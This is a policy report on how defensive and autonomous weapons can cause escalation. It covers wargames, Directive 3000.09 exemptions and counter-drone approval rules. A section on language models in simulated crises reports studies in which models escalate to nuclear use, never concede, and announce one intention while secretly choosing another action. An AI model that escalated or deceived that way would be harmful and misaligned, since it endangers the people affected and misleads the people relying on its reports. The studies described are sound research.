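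Phalanx is among the defensive weapons least likely to cause escalation, because its short range makes it no threat to anyone who stays away from the ship. The SM-6 was also mainly a defensive missile until the US Navy adapted it to sink ships. An opponent who knows how many SM-6s a destroyer carries still can't tell how many its captain plans to keep for defence.

Russia and the United States argued for years over whether an American missile-defence site at Deveselu in Romania, which opened in 2016, could be used to attack Russia. The site uses a land version of the Mk 41 launcher, which on warships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. In August 2019, just after leaving the treaty that had banned such missiles on land, the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on the Californian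 coast. Russia said the test proved that the Romanian site could be used to attack it.

Software makes Jervis's distinction harder to apply. Satellite images can show how many launchers there are and roughly how far forward they are, but not software settings such as a speed limit, a list of permitted targets or an automatic mode. Two batteries that look identical from above could have very different scopes, and a cautious opponent will assume the wider one.

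### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A government escalates deliberately when it takes a step it knows will intensify the conflict, as the United States did when it moved from shooting down Houthi missiles to bombing Yemen.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a commander intends an action but doesn't expect the opponent to see it as crossing a line. Suppose a commander extends a battery's engagement zone from 40 to 100 kilometres so it can reach bombers before they release their weapons. The next day, the battery shoots down a reconnaissance aircraft that had flown the same route unharmed for months. The commander considers this ordinary air defence, but the other side sees a new policy of attacking its aircraft.

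Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the action, because equipment failed, a crew misread a track or someone fired without permission. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported an American missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction and did not pass on the alarm. Defense One (2015) uses the case to argue that a person in the decision process can stop such an accident from escalating.

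An accident may not lead to escalation even when it kills many people. Two weeks after USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq. Iran was losing ground and short of money, which probably mattered more, but some historians think its leaders also took the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war in earnest. If so, mistaking an accident for a deliberate act made them more cautious.

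These categories depend on one side's intentions, which the other side has to guess. Drift in a defensive system makes them harder to guess. If a setting has loosened over several months without anyone deciding to loosen it, a government that denies having changed its policy may be telling the truth and still not be believed.

### A simple model of action and response

Suppose that two sides, A and B, take turns. Each answers the other's last action with one of its own, whose size is the last action multiplied by a fixed number, the gain. If A's gain is g_A and B's is g_B, and A starts with an action of size 1, then A's action after n full rounds has the size:

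(g_A × g_B)^n

The conflict grows if the product of the gains is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1.

| A's gain | B's gain | Change per full round | Size after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | × 1.44 | 6.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | × 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | × 0.90 | 0.59 |

With both gains at 1.2, each response is only a fifth larger than the action that provoked it, but the actions grow about sixfold in five rounds. In the last row, B's restraint is enough to de-escalate the exchange, even though A always responds with 50% more force than B used. B may find this restraint hard to justify at home, since it suffers more harm than it inflicts.

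Misperception can cause escalation even when both sides intend restraint. Suppose each side means to answer with 90% of what it received but believes the other's action was 25% larger than it really was. Each response is then 0.9 × 1.25, or 1.125, times the size of the action it answers, though the government responding could honestly say it was smaller. After five rounds, with each side responding once per round, the action has more than tripled. With accurate perception, it would have fallen to about a third of its original size.

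In the model, automation mainly shortens each round. At a gain of 1.44 per round, an action grows a thousandfold in about 19 rounds. Leaders have nearly three weeks to notice and stop if each round takes a day, but only 19 minutes if each takes a minute. Faster rounds do not themselves change the gain, although a machine that responds to every provocation may in practice have a higher gain than a government that lets some pass.

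The model leaves out most of what ends real crises. Governments change their minds, pause, send private messages, or choose a response that looks forceful but does little harm. They also run out of weapons. A destroyer with 60 missiles can't keep multiplying its response, and an army that has already committed all its aircraft can't send 1.44 times as many. The "size" of an action also has no natural unit, since a sunk ship and a cyberattack don't share a scale. The gain is useful for comparing policies, but nobody can measure it and use it to predict a war.

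### Flash war

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Automated trading programs made this "flash crash" much worse by reacting to each other. Paul Scharre, writing in Foreign Policy (2018), warned that autonomous weapons could produce a "flash war" in the same way. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked whether military systems could interact so quickly that people would struggle to control the escalation.

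The argument assumes that if one side automates its responses, the other has to do the same or react too late. Each system may work as intended, but nobody has tested the two together because neither side will share its software with the other.

After the crash, American regulators strengthened the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no such mechanism. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law applies the comparison to software that advises commanders, and proposes automatic circuit breakers for military AI.

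War is more dangerous than a stock market crash partly because it is harder to stop and reverse. An exchange can halt all trading at once because every trade passes through it, but no authority can switch off two opposing armies. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, while a military loss such as a sunk ship can't be undone.

Weapons are slower and scarcer than the share orders of a trading program, which can place thousands a second at almost no cost. A missile takes minutes to arrive, and a warship carries a limited number. Escalation also depends on the type of weapon. Two ships with Phalanx guns in automatic mode will not start a battle with each other, because each gun fires only at things that fly towards its own ship. For a chain reaction, one side's system has to hit something that triggers automatic retaliation from the other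 side's system. Suppose a battery shoots down a patrol aircraft, and the aircraft's owner has a system that fires at the battery's radar without human approval. The danger comes from the second system's authority to strike the source of an attack, and a government can withhold that authority while leaving its interceptors on automatic.

The analogy fits cyber defence best, because software can counterattack in milliseconds and repeat the attack for free. Outside that field, no publicly known conflict has started or grown as a flash war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the risks that analysts have predicted from military AI. CNAS (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, also addresses a hypothetical risk when it recommends that the United States and China agree on measures to keep incidents between uncrewed vehicles from worsening a crisis.

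### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

The best-known attempt to explore these risks is a wargame by RAND, an American research institute, which published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in East Asia, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. People played the countries and decided how much to leave to their imaginary machines.

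The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, gives a move-by-move account. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders. The attack achieved little because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with the missile defences on their warships set to fully autonomous, but China only watched.

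China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players were bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, whose defences stopped only some of them. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

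Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. The first human deaths ended that possibility. "It was a different game after that," she says. The machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage, according to Wong, and the study concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

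The sequence of moves supports the narrower reading that the machines contributed to the escalation by confusing people, above all with the one-ship blockade. Japan and the United States made the most serious choice, to sink a crewed submarine, after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. China may have thought it was risking little, because until then it had destroyed only uncrewed ships and aircraft.

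The players also used the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. By switching a ship's missile defence to automatic, they showed the opponent that the ship would fire back even if its captain hesitated. This gives commanders a political reason to widen a system's authority, in addition to the military reason of saving time. China was not visibly deterred in the game, and an automatic mode can deter only an opponent who knows it is on. A commander who uses it as a signal accepts the risk of a mistaken shot throughout the crisis, even when no missile is coming.

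RAND suggested that the risk of escalation depends on whether people or machines make the decisions and which of them are exposed to attack. Escalation is less likely when people decide and machines are exposed, because people can intervene and losing a machine matters less than losing a person. It is most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. In the wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. The safer arrangement put the allies at a disadvantage, because they were left reacting while China chose when to escalate.

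A single game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Other players might have ignored the blockade or spared the submarine. The players were also guessing how AI would behave, and the blockade was strange partly because someone had to imagine how a strange machine would act. The study is described as exploratory and recommends more games.

### Language models in simulated crises

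Researchers have since replaced the human players with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models predict text and are a different kind of AI from the systems that control missiles. Militaries have begun to use language models to summarise information and suggest plans, so it matters whether their suggestions tend towards escalation.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, set the pattern for later studies. Eight copies of a model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2) and ran each simulation ten times. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only one whose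 behavior had not been trained with human ratings, escalated most severely. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the version of the game that starts without a conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model they chose because it had little safety training and would be hard to restrain. They then made two changes that any user can make. They changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

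| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes about balancing its goals against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt helped much less, reducing the score by about 8%. With the de-escalation instruction, the simulated countries used no nuclear weapons. They had rarely used them without it, averaging 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each run, or about six in all ten runs.

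Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation, as they found, a different 50 words could presumably increase it, and an officer under pressure might write them without realising. They tested only one model, ten times per setting, and did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims, so a model that always surrendered would also score well.

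*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer, more detailed game. Three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

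| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14%, both by simulated accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

(The wins exclude games each model played against itself.) At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever made a concession, though the options ranged from small concessions to complete surrender. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats.

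GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is the finding most relevant to operational pressure. In open-ended games the model was restrained, and opponents learned to exploit its restraint. When the scenario set a final turn, the most escalatory action it typically took in a game rose from nuclear posturing to a level above threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

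The rules of the game may also explain some of the aggression. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A player who made a concession would therefore normally lose territory, and the models could learn this from the results of earlier turns. In real crises, however, the side that stops escalating first sometimes benefits.

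League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, raise a similar doubt in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after running their own small test. In their game, two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

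This was not a replication of Payne's study, because the games differed in several ways at once and League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They say they can't tell whether the escalation comes from the models, their training texts or the design of the games. They add that running one model a thousand times would not settle this, because every run would share the same bias. They propose a few hundred runs of a single model in a single scenario, changing only the objectives and the way players choose moves. No one appears to have published that experiment.

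Comparisons of AI and human players have produced mixed results. Payne cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China crisis. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, found the opposite in a game about Taiwan. The human team consistently escalated and signalled its willingness to confront China, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that wargames produce data about people, whose experience and habits shape every move, and that much of a game's value comes from asking the players afterwards why they acted as they did. A language model can also give reasons for its actions, but they may not describe how it reached the decision.

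None of these experiments tested an air-defence weapon. Phalanx and learned classifiers that separate drones from birds do not assess an opponent's reputation or choose between negotiation and nuclear war. The experiments are relevant to defensive systems only where a language model advises the people who set the limits, for example by recommending that a commander switch to automatic mode or strike a launch site. The models' sensitivity to deadlines and objectives is a good reason for caution in that role, because a headquarters under attack has both.

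### How defence can restrain retaliation

In the action-response model, an effective defence can reduce the gain. If leaders respond to the damage they suffer and interceptors prevent most of the damage, a large attack may bring only a small reply.

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, offers some support for this. It calculates where a rocket will land and fires only if the rocket threatens a populated or important place. As far as public descriptions show, this is conventional automation. In November 2012, armed groups in Gaza fired about 1,500 rockets in eight days. Israel reported that Iron Dome stopped about 85% of those it tried to intercept, and six Israelis died in the fighting. The government had called up reservists for a ground invasion but accepted a ceasefire instead. Many Israeli officials gave Iron Dome some of the credit because it had given them time to decide.

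In 2014 Iron Dome reportedly worked at least as well as before, but Israel invaded anyway, largely because fighters were using tunnels to cross under the border. Interceptors had relieved the pressure from rockets but could not stop attacks through the tunnels. The physicist Theodore Postol and other critics argued that Iron Dome destroyed far fewer warheads than Israel claimed, and that sirens and shelters accounted for many of the lives saved. Israel rejected this. The dispute matters mainly for judging how well the system worked and less for judging its political effect, because low casualties may restrain a government whatever their cause.

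Iran's attack of 13–14 April 2024 is a clearer case. After an Israeli air strike killed senior Iranian officers at a consular building in Damascus, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Jordan stopped almost all of them. A few missiles damaged an air base, and a seven-year-old girl was badly wounded. President Biden urged Israel to treat the defence as a victory. Israel carried out a small strike on an air-defence site near Isfahan on 19 April. Iran played it down, and the exchange stopped.

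Israel would very likely have responded more forcefully if 300 weapons had landed, but interception was only one of the reasons for its restraint. Iran had given its neighbours notice of the attack, which helped the defenders prepare and suggested that it wanted to limit the consequences. The United States was pressing Israel to hold back and had said it would not join a counterattack. The restraint didn't last. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles on 1 October, more of them got through, and Israel replied that month with much heavier strikes. In June 2025 Israel started a twelve-day war with Iran.

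Uncrewed aircraft can have a similar effect because their loss leaves no crew deaths to avenge. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran crisis games with military officers and other security professionals. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less forcefully than teams that lost an aircraft with people on board. This fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

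The same indifference can encourage forces to shoot drones down. If everyone expects a mild response to the loss of a drone, commanders can let their air defences fire at drones on weaker evidence. RAND's players did something similar when China shot down the uncrewed submarine hunters, and the response killed a submarine's crew.

### Whether protection emboldens

Critics of missile defence argue that protection encourages the protected side to take risks. A government whose citizens are fairly safe has less reason to compromise with the people firing at them. It may also be more willing to start a fight, since it expects to survive the retaliation. If the critics are right, interceptors in the model would lower the gain within each crisis but make the first action larger or more frequent.

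Israel's repeated wars in Gaza are consistent with this, because the country became able to tolerate rocket fire for years, but they are equally consistent with a conflict that would have continued anyway. Testing the claim would require comparing Israel with a version of itself that had the same enemies but no Iron Dome. The attackers' response is easier to observe. In May 2021 armed groups in Gaza fired more than 4,000 rockets in 11 days, about twice the daily rate of 2012, partly in large salvoes meant to overwhelm the interceptors. A defence can therefore lead attackers to fire more weapons even while it reduces the harm those weapons do.

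The fear that a defense will embolden its owner is strongest for nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 20. The shield is nearly useless against an attack by all 100, because 80 get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 80 of the other side's missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the 20 that remain. The country without a shield has to consider this even if its rival has no intention of striking first. It can respond by building more missiles, which starts an arms race, or by preparing to launch them sooner, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

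The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty strictly limiting defences against long-range missiles. Supporters of missile defence replied that deliberately leaving citizens unprotected was perverse, and that a small shield against a country with a few missiles threatened nobody else. The United States left the treaty in 2002, citing the danger from such countries. Golden Dome is harder to justify that way, because the order behind it also covers missiles from Russia and China.

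## Weapons reviews, exemptions and supplier limits

A treaty can limit how many interceptors a country builds, but governments mostly decide for themselves what each weapon may do. They decide much of this in a weapons review, an official check that a weapon is lawful, safe and consistent with policy. Officials usually review a weapon before crews receive it, so they have to judge it by how they expect it to be used. If a crew later fires it at other targets or from other places, the approval may no longer cover that use.

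The main American rules for weapons that choose their own targets are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive exempts many defensive weapons from its strictest review.

### Directive 3000.09 as a procedure

The latest public version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect on 25 January 2023 and classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon is also operator-supervised if a person can step in and stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

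A specific group means something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a type of aircraft. An operator who tells a battery to shoot down four jets on the screen is therefore using it semi-autonomously. If the operator tells it to shoot down any jet of that type, the battery is selecting the targets. Phalanx and Patriot are autonomous weapons when they run in automatic mode, although neither needs machine learning to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

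A weapon that can fire either with or without crew approval counts as autonomous, even if its crews always approve each shot. This rule is sensible because a crew under attack can change modes in seconds.

Officials first check whether the directive covers the system. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that isn't a weapon. They then check whether the weapon has an autonomous mode and, if so, whether an exemption applies. If none applies, the weapon needs a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it in the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

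At the first review, officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must be able to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or request an operator's input. They also look at the risk to things that aren't targets, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, they expect test results and a full legal review. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its environment, data and use, which is the directive's most direct protection against drift.

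None of these checks requires a person to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgement here means broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how to approve weapons that work without one.

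How often the Pentagon has used the senior review is unclear. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop (2023). DefenseScoop could not get the Pentagon to say whether that had changed. Congress has since required the Pentagon to send it an annual report on autonomous weapons until 2029 and to notify it of any waiver, but the public may still not learn how often the review is used.

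### The exemption for local defence

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if it engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people, and is "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". It must also protect an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft that has people in it. A Phalanx gun on a destroyer and C-RAM at a staffed base both qualify, because they fire at objects, an operator can stop them, and the people they protect may have only seconds before an attack hits. The usual testing, training and legal review still apply.

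The exemption was narrower in the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel targets |
| Occupied bases | Static defence | Also networked defence, with the weapon somewhere else |
| Crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft | Weapons on board | Also networked defence |
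| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if the weapon defends them against materiel targets |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not start selecting targets | No equivalent sentence |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time and area |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Could not cover the legal review | Can cover the whole senior review, including its legal check |

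The 2023 version of the directive widened the exemption, both in where a weapon may defend from and in what it may defend. A Pentagon official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change" in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) mostly agreed. They thought that a new flowchart and an advisory working group made the old procedure usable for the first time. The official's description is fair for the whole document, which grew from 15 pages to 24, but less accurate for the exemption.

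Networked defence makes technical sense because an interceptor may work best several kilometres from the base it protects. But the directive sets no maximum distance, so the permitted distance depends on how officials interpret the word "local".

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels is even looser, because it omits the conditions about local defence and urgent attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop, as long as the weapon defends the robot and aims at equipment. A gun on an uncrewed boat need only be defending the boat, even if the navy sends the boat close to an enemy's coast.

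Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit the use of waivers. It also noted that the new text drops the word "human" before "operator", but this makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The new waiver matters more because it lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense set aside the legal check in the senior review, although another paragraph still requires each military service to have lawyers review its weapons.

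Some jammers and cyber defences can act with even less supervision. A jammer that only disrupts a drone's electronics is exempt even if no operator supervises it, provided that it uses non-lethal force against equipment. The directive has excluded cyber capabilities since 2012, so software that strikes back inside a foreign network needs no review under it, although other laws and orders would apply.

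Software that recommends targets to people is harder to classify, because it isn't a weapon by itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Otherwise, officials could review a missile without examining the software that recommended its target.

### Where the exemption should end

The imaginary gun that protects a base from rockets shows which changes ought to send a weapon to senior review.

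| Change to the gun's use | Still exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It fires at attack drones too | Yes | Drones are equipment, and the attack is urgent |
| A lower speed limit lets light aircraft meet its criteria | Probably | Nobody intends to hit them, and an aircraft is equipment |
| It fires at the mortar crew | No | The targets are people |
| It fires at a mortar after the attack has ended | No | There is no attack left to intercept |
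| It guards a fuel store where nobody works | No | The installation has no personnel |
| Its crew drives it forward to ambush aircraft | No | It no longer protects the base |
| The operator loses the means to stop it | No | It is no longer operator-supervised |

Widening a gun's scope to include light aircraft is the change most likely to kill a bystander, yet it probably leaves the exemption intact. The exemption depends on how a weapon is "intended to be used", and if the gun's scope has drifted, perhaps nobody intended the new use.

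The directive partly deals with this by requiring regional commanders to continually ensure that weapons "are not employed or modified" outside the exemptions without specific approval. Because the rule covers how weapons are employed, a commander can break it just by using an unaltered gun in a new way.

A commander who wants to obey the rule needs to know what the original exemption assumed. Under the directive, officials should document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding, but nothing requires them to update the document afterwards. A weapon that has been through senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures become substantially different from what the officials approved. An exempt weapon needs no such review as long as its new use still fits the exemption. For example, a gun moved from an empty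 desert to the edge of a city stays exempt if it still guards an occupied base.

The weapon's owners must still watch for changes that call for more testing, but there are signs that some may not do so. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. The Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage or were not weapons.

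### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Secretary of Defense, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive.

The deadline was 3 September. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated text, so if one exists, nobody outside the government can say what it changes. By law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, but the notice doesn't have to be public. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

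The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what to expect. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer or faster reviews. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing them. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a weapon that fires by itself could qualify if somebody can correct it afterwards.

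An annual review could help keep the rules up to date. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date after six months. The Pentagon could use each review to find weapons that are now used in ways their exemptions don't cover, or it could rewrite the exemptions to match what units have started doing.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions a week after the memorandum (Gallego, 2026). He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. His question covered autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI that recommends targets, a broader range than the directive covers. He also asked how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from manipulating a hastily fielded system into shooting at friendly forces or civilians. An ally might respond to such an incident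 by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give the enemy a reason to cause one.

It is reasonable to ask about friendly fire first, given the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns. Both times, the people who fired relied on identification that had failed, and more testing or practice might have exposed the problem beforehand. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after he wrote, and no reply appears to have become public since.

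Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was less worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define that phrase. It would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons, which would help to show whether the weapons had gone beyond what was approved.

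### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to shorten the time units wait for permission to use counter-drone equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The directive's update was overdue at the time.

If another service, command or federal agency has already cleared a configuration, a use or a test result, approvers must now use its documents to speed up the decision for a commander who faces the same threat. When tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, which let units start using the equipment while officials finish the paperwork.

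*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives the rules for safety and legal reviews. Once a service has checked that a weapon is safe in a particular configuration and use, it may not check again unless a material change adds a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their review within ten days of receiving the information they need.

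The memorandum also makes requests harder to refuse. An official who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. The announcement mentions no similar report for approvals. The Standing Rules of Engagement create a similar incentive for commanders.

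Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction itself is narrower and removes a deputy general counsel who was to support these programmes and help coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The task force is therefore responsible for getting equipment out quickly, coordinating the safety reviews and forwarding the legal ones. This may save time, but it leaves fewer people outside the programme to object.

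The memorandum does not change the rules for operational use, including the federal law on protecting certain military sites in the United States from drones, so a crew needs the same grounds to fire as before. It does change how soon crews have weapons and in how many places.

There is a strong case for moving faster. Unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, sometimes reportedly in coordinated groups, and attack drones have killed American troops abroad. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the task force called slow bureaucracy unacceptable when the threat moved so quickly. If the Army has tested a jammer thoroughly, an identical test by the Air Force may add no information, and it leaves the base unprotected in the meantime. The department wants to cut some approvals from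 months to days or weeks. Interim approvals can also be safer than making units wait, because a unit that gets no answer may improvise.

A sound approval can become unsound when the system is moved to another base. Suppose, using invented numbers, that tests show a counter-drone gun wrongly classifying one light aircraft in 1,000 as a hostile drone. It would make that error about once every 200 days near a remote base with five light aircraft a day, but every two or three days near a base with 400 a day. The system, configuration and use case are the same at both bases, so a hurried official could decide that nothing material had changed.

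A careful official could reach the opposite conclusion, because heavier air traffic creates a new risk. The department could remove the doubt by listing location and local air traffic among the things that have to match. Directive 3000.09 already treats a different operating environment as a possible reason for a new senior review, but an exempt counter-drone weapon did not go through an initial senior review.

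Approvals can also build on each other. Suppose one base gets an interim approval for a gun, a second base cites that approval, and a third cites the second's. Someone signed each approval, but the only test may have taken place in a desert where no aircraft flew. The gun's use would then have drifted, even though each step looked like authorised expansion, because nobody would have decided that the gun was suitable everywhere.

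### What suppliers allow

Companies that supply AI models can also restrict a system's scope by writing limits into the contract, whereas a gun maker has little control over its product after delivery. If the model runs on servers that the supplier controls, the supplier may also be able to block a use.

In January 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, replaced its general ban on military uses of its models with narrower bans, including one on developing weapons. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms company, to help detect, assess and respond to drone attacks. OpenAI presented the work as purely defensive, a way to protect troops from drones. The Washington Post reported that some employees were unconvinced and asked how the company would prevent its technology from being used against aircraft with pilots. Their concern was reasonable, because a limit on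 targets is hard for a supplier to enforce once its software is built into someone else's weapon.

OpenAI's later terms were much broader. In February 2026 it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks for all lawful purposes, with some exclusions. Under the wording OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This may exclude very little, since Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement, not human control of each shot. As a practical safeguard, OpenAI also pointed out that its models would run only on cloud servers, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would probably need a model on board.

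The published terms also cite the directive by its January 2023 date. OpenAI argued that the standards of that time would still bind the Pentagon if policy changed. If so, a looser directive would not automatically loosen the contract, though an outsider could neither check nor enforce compliance.

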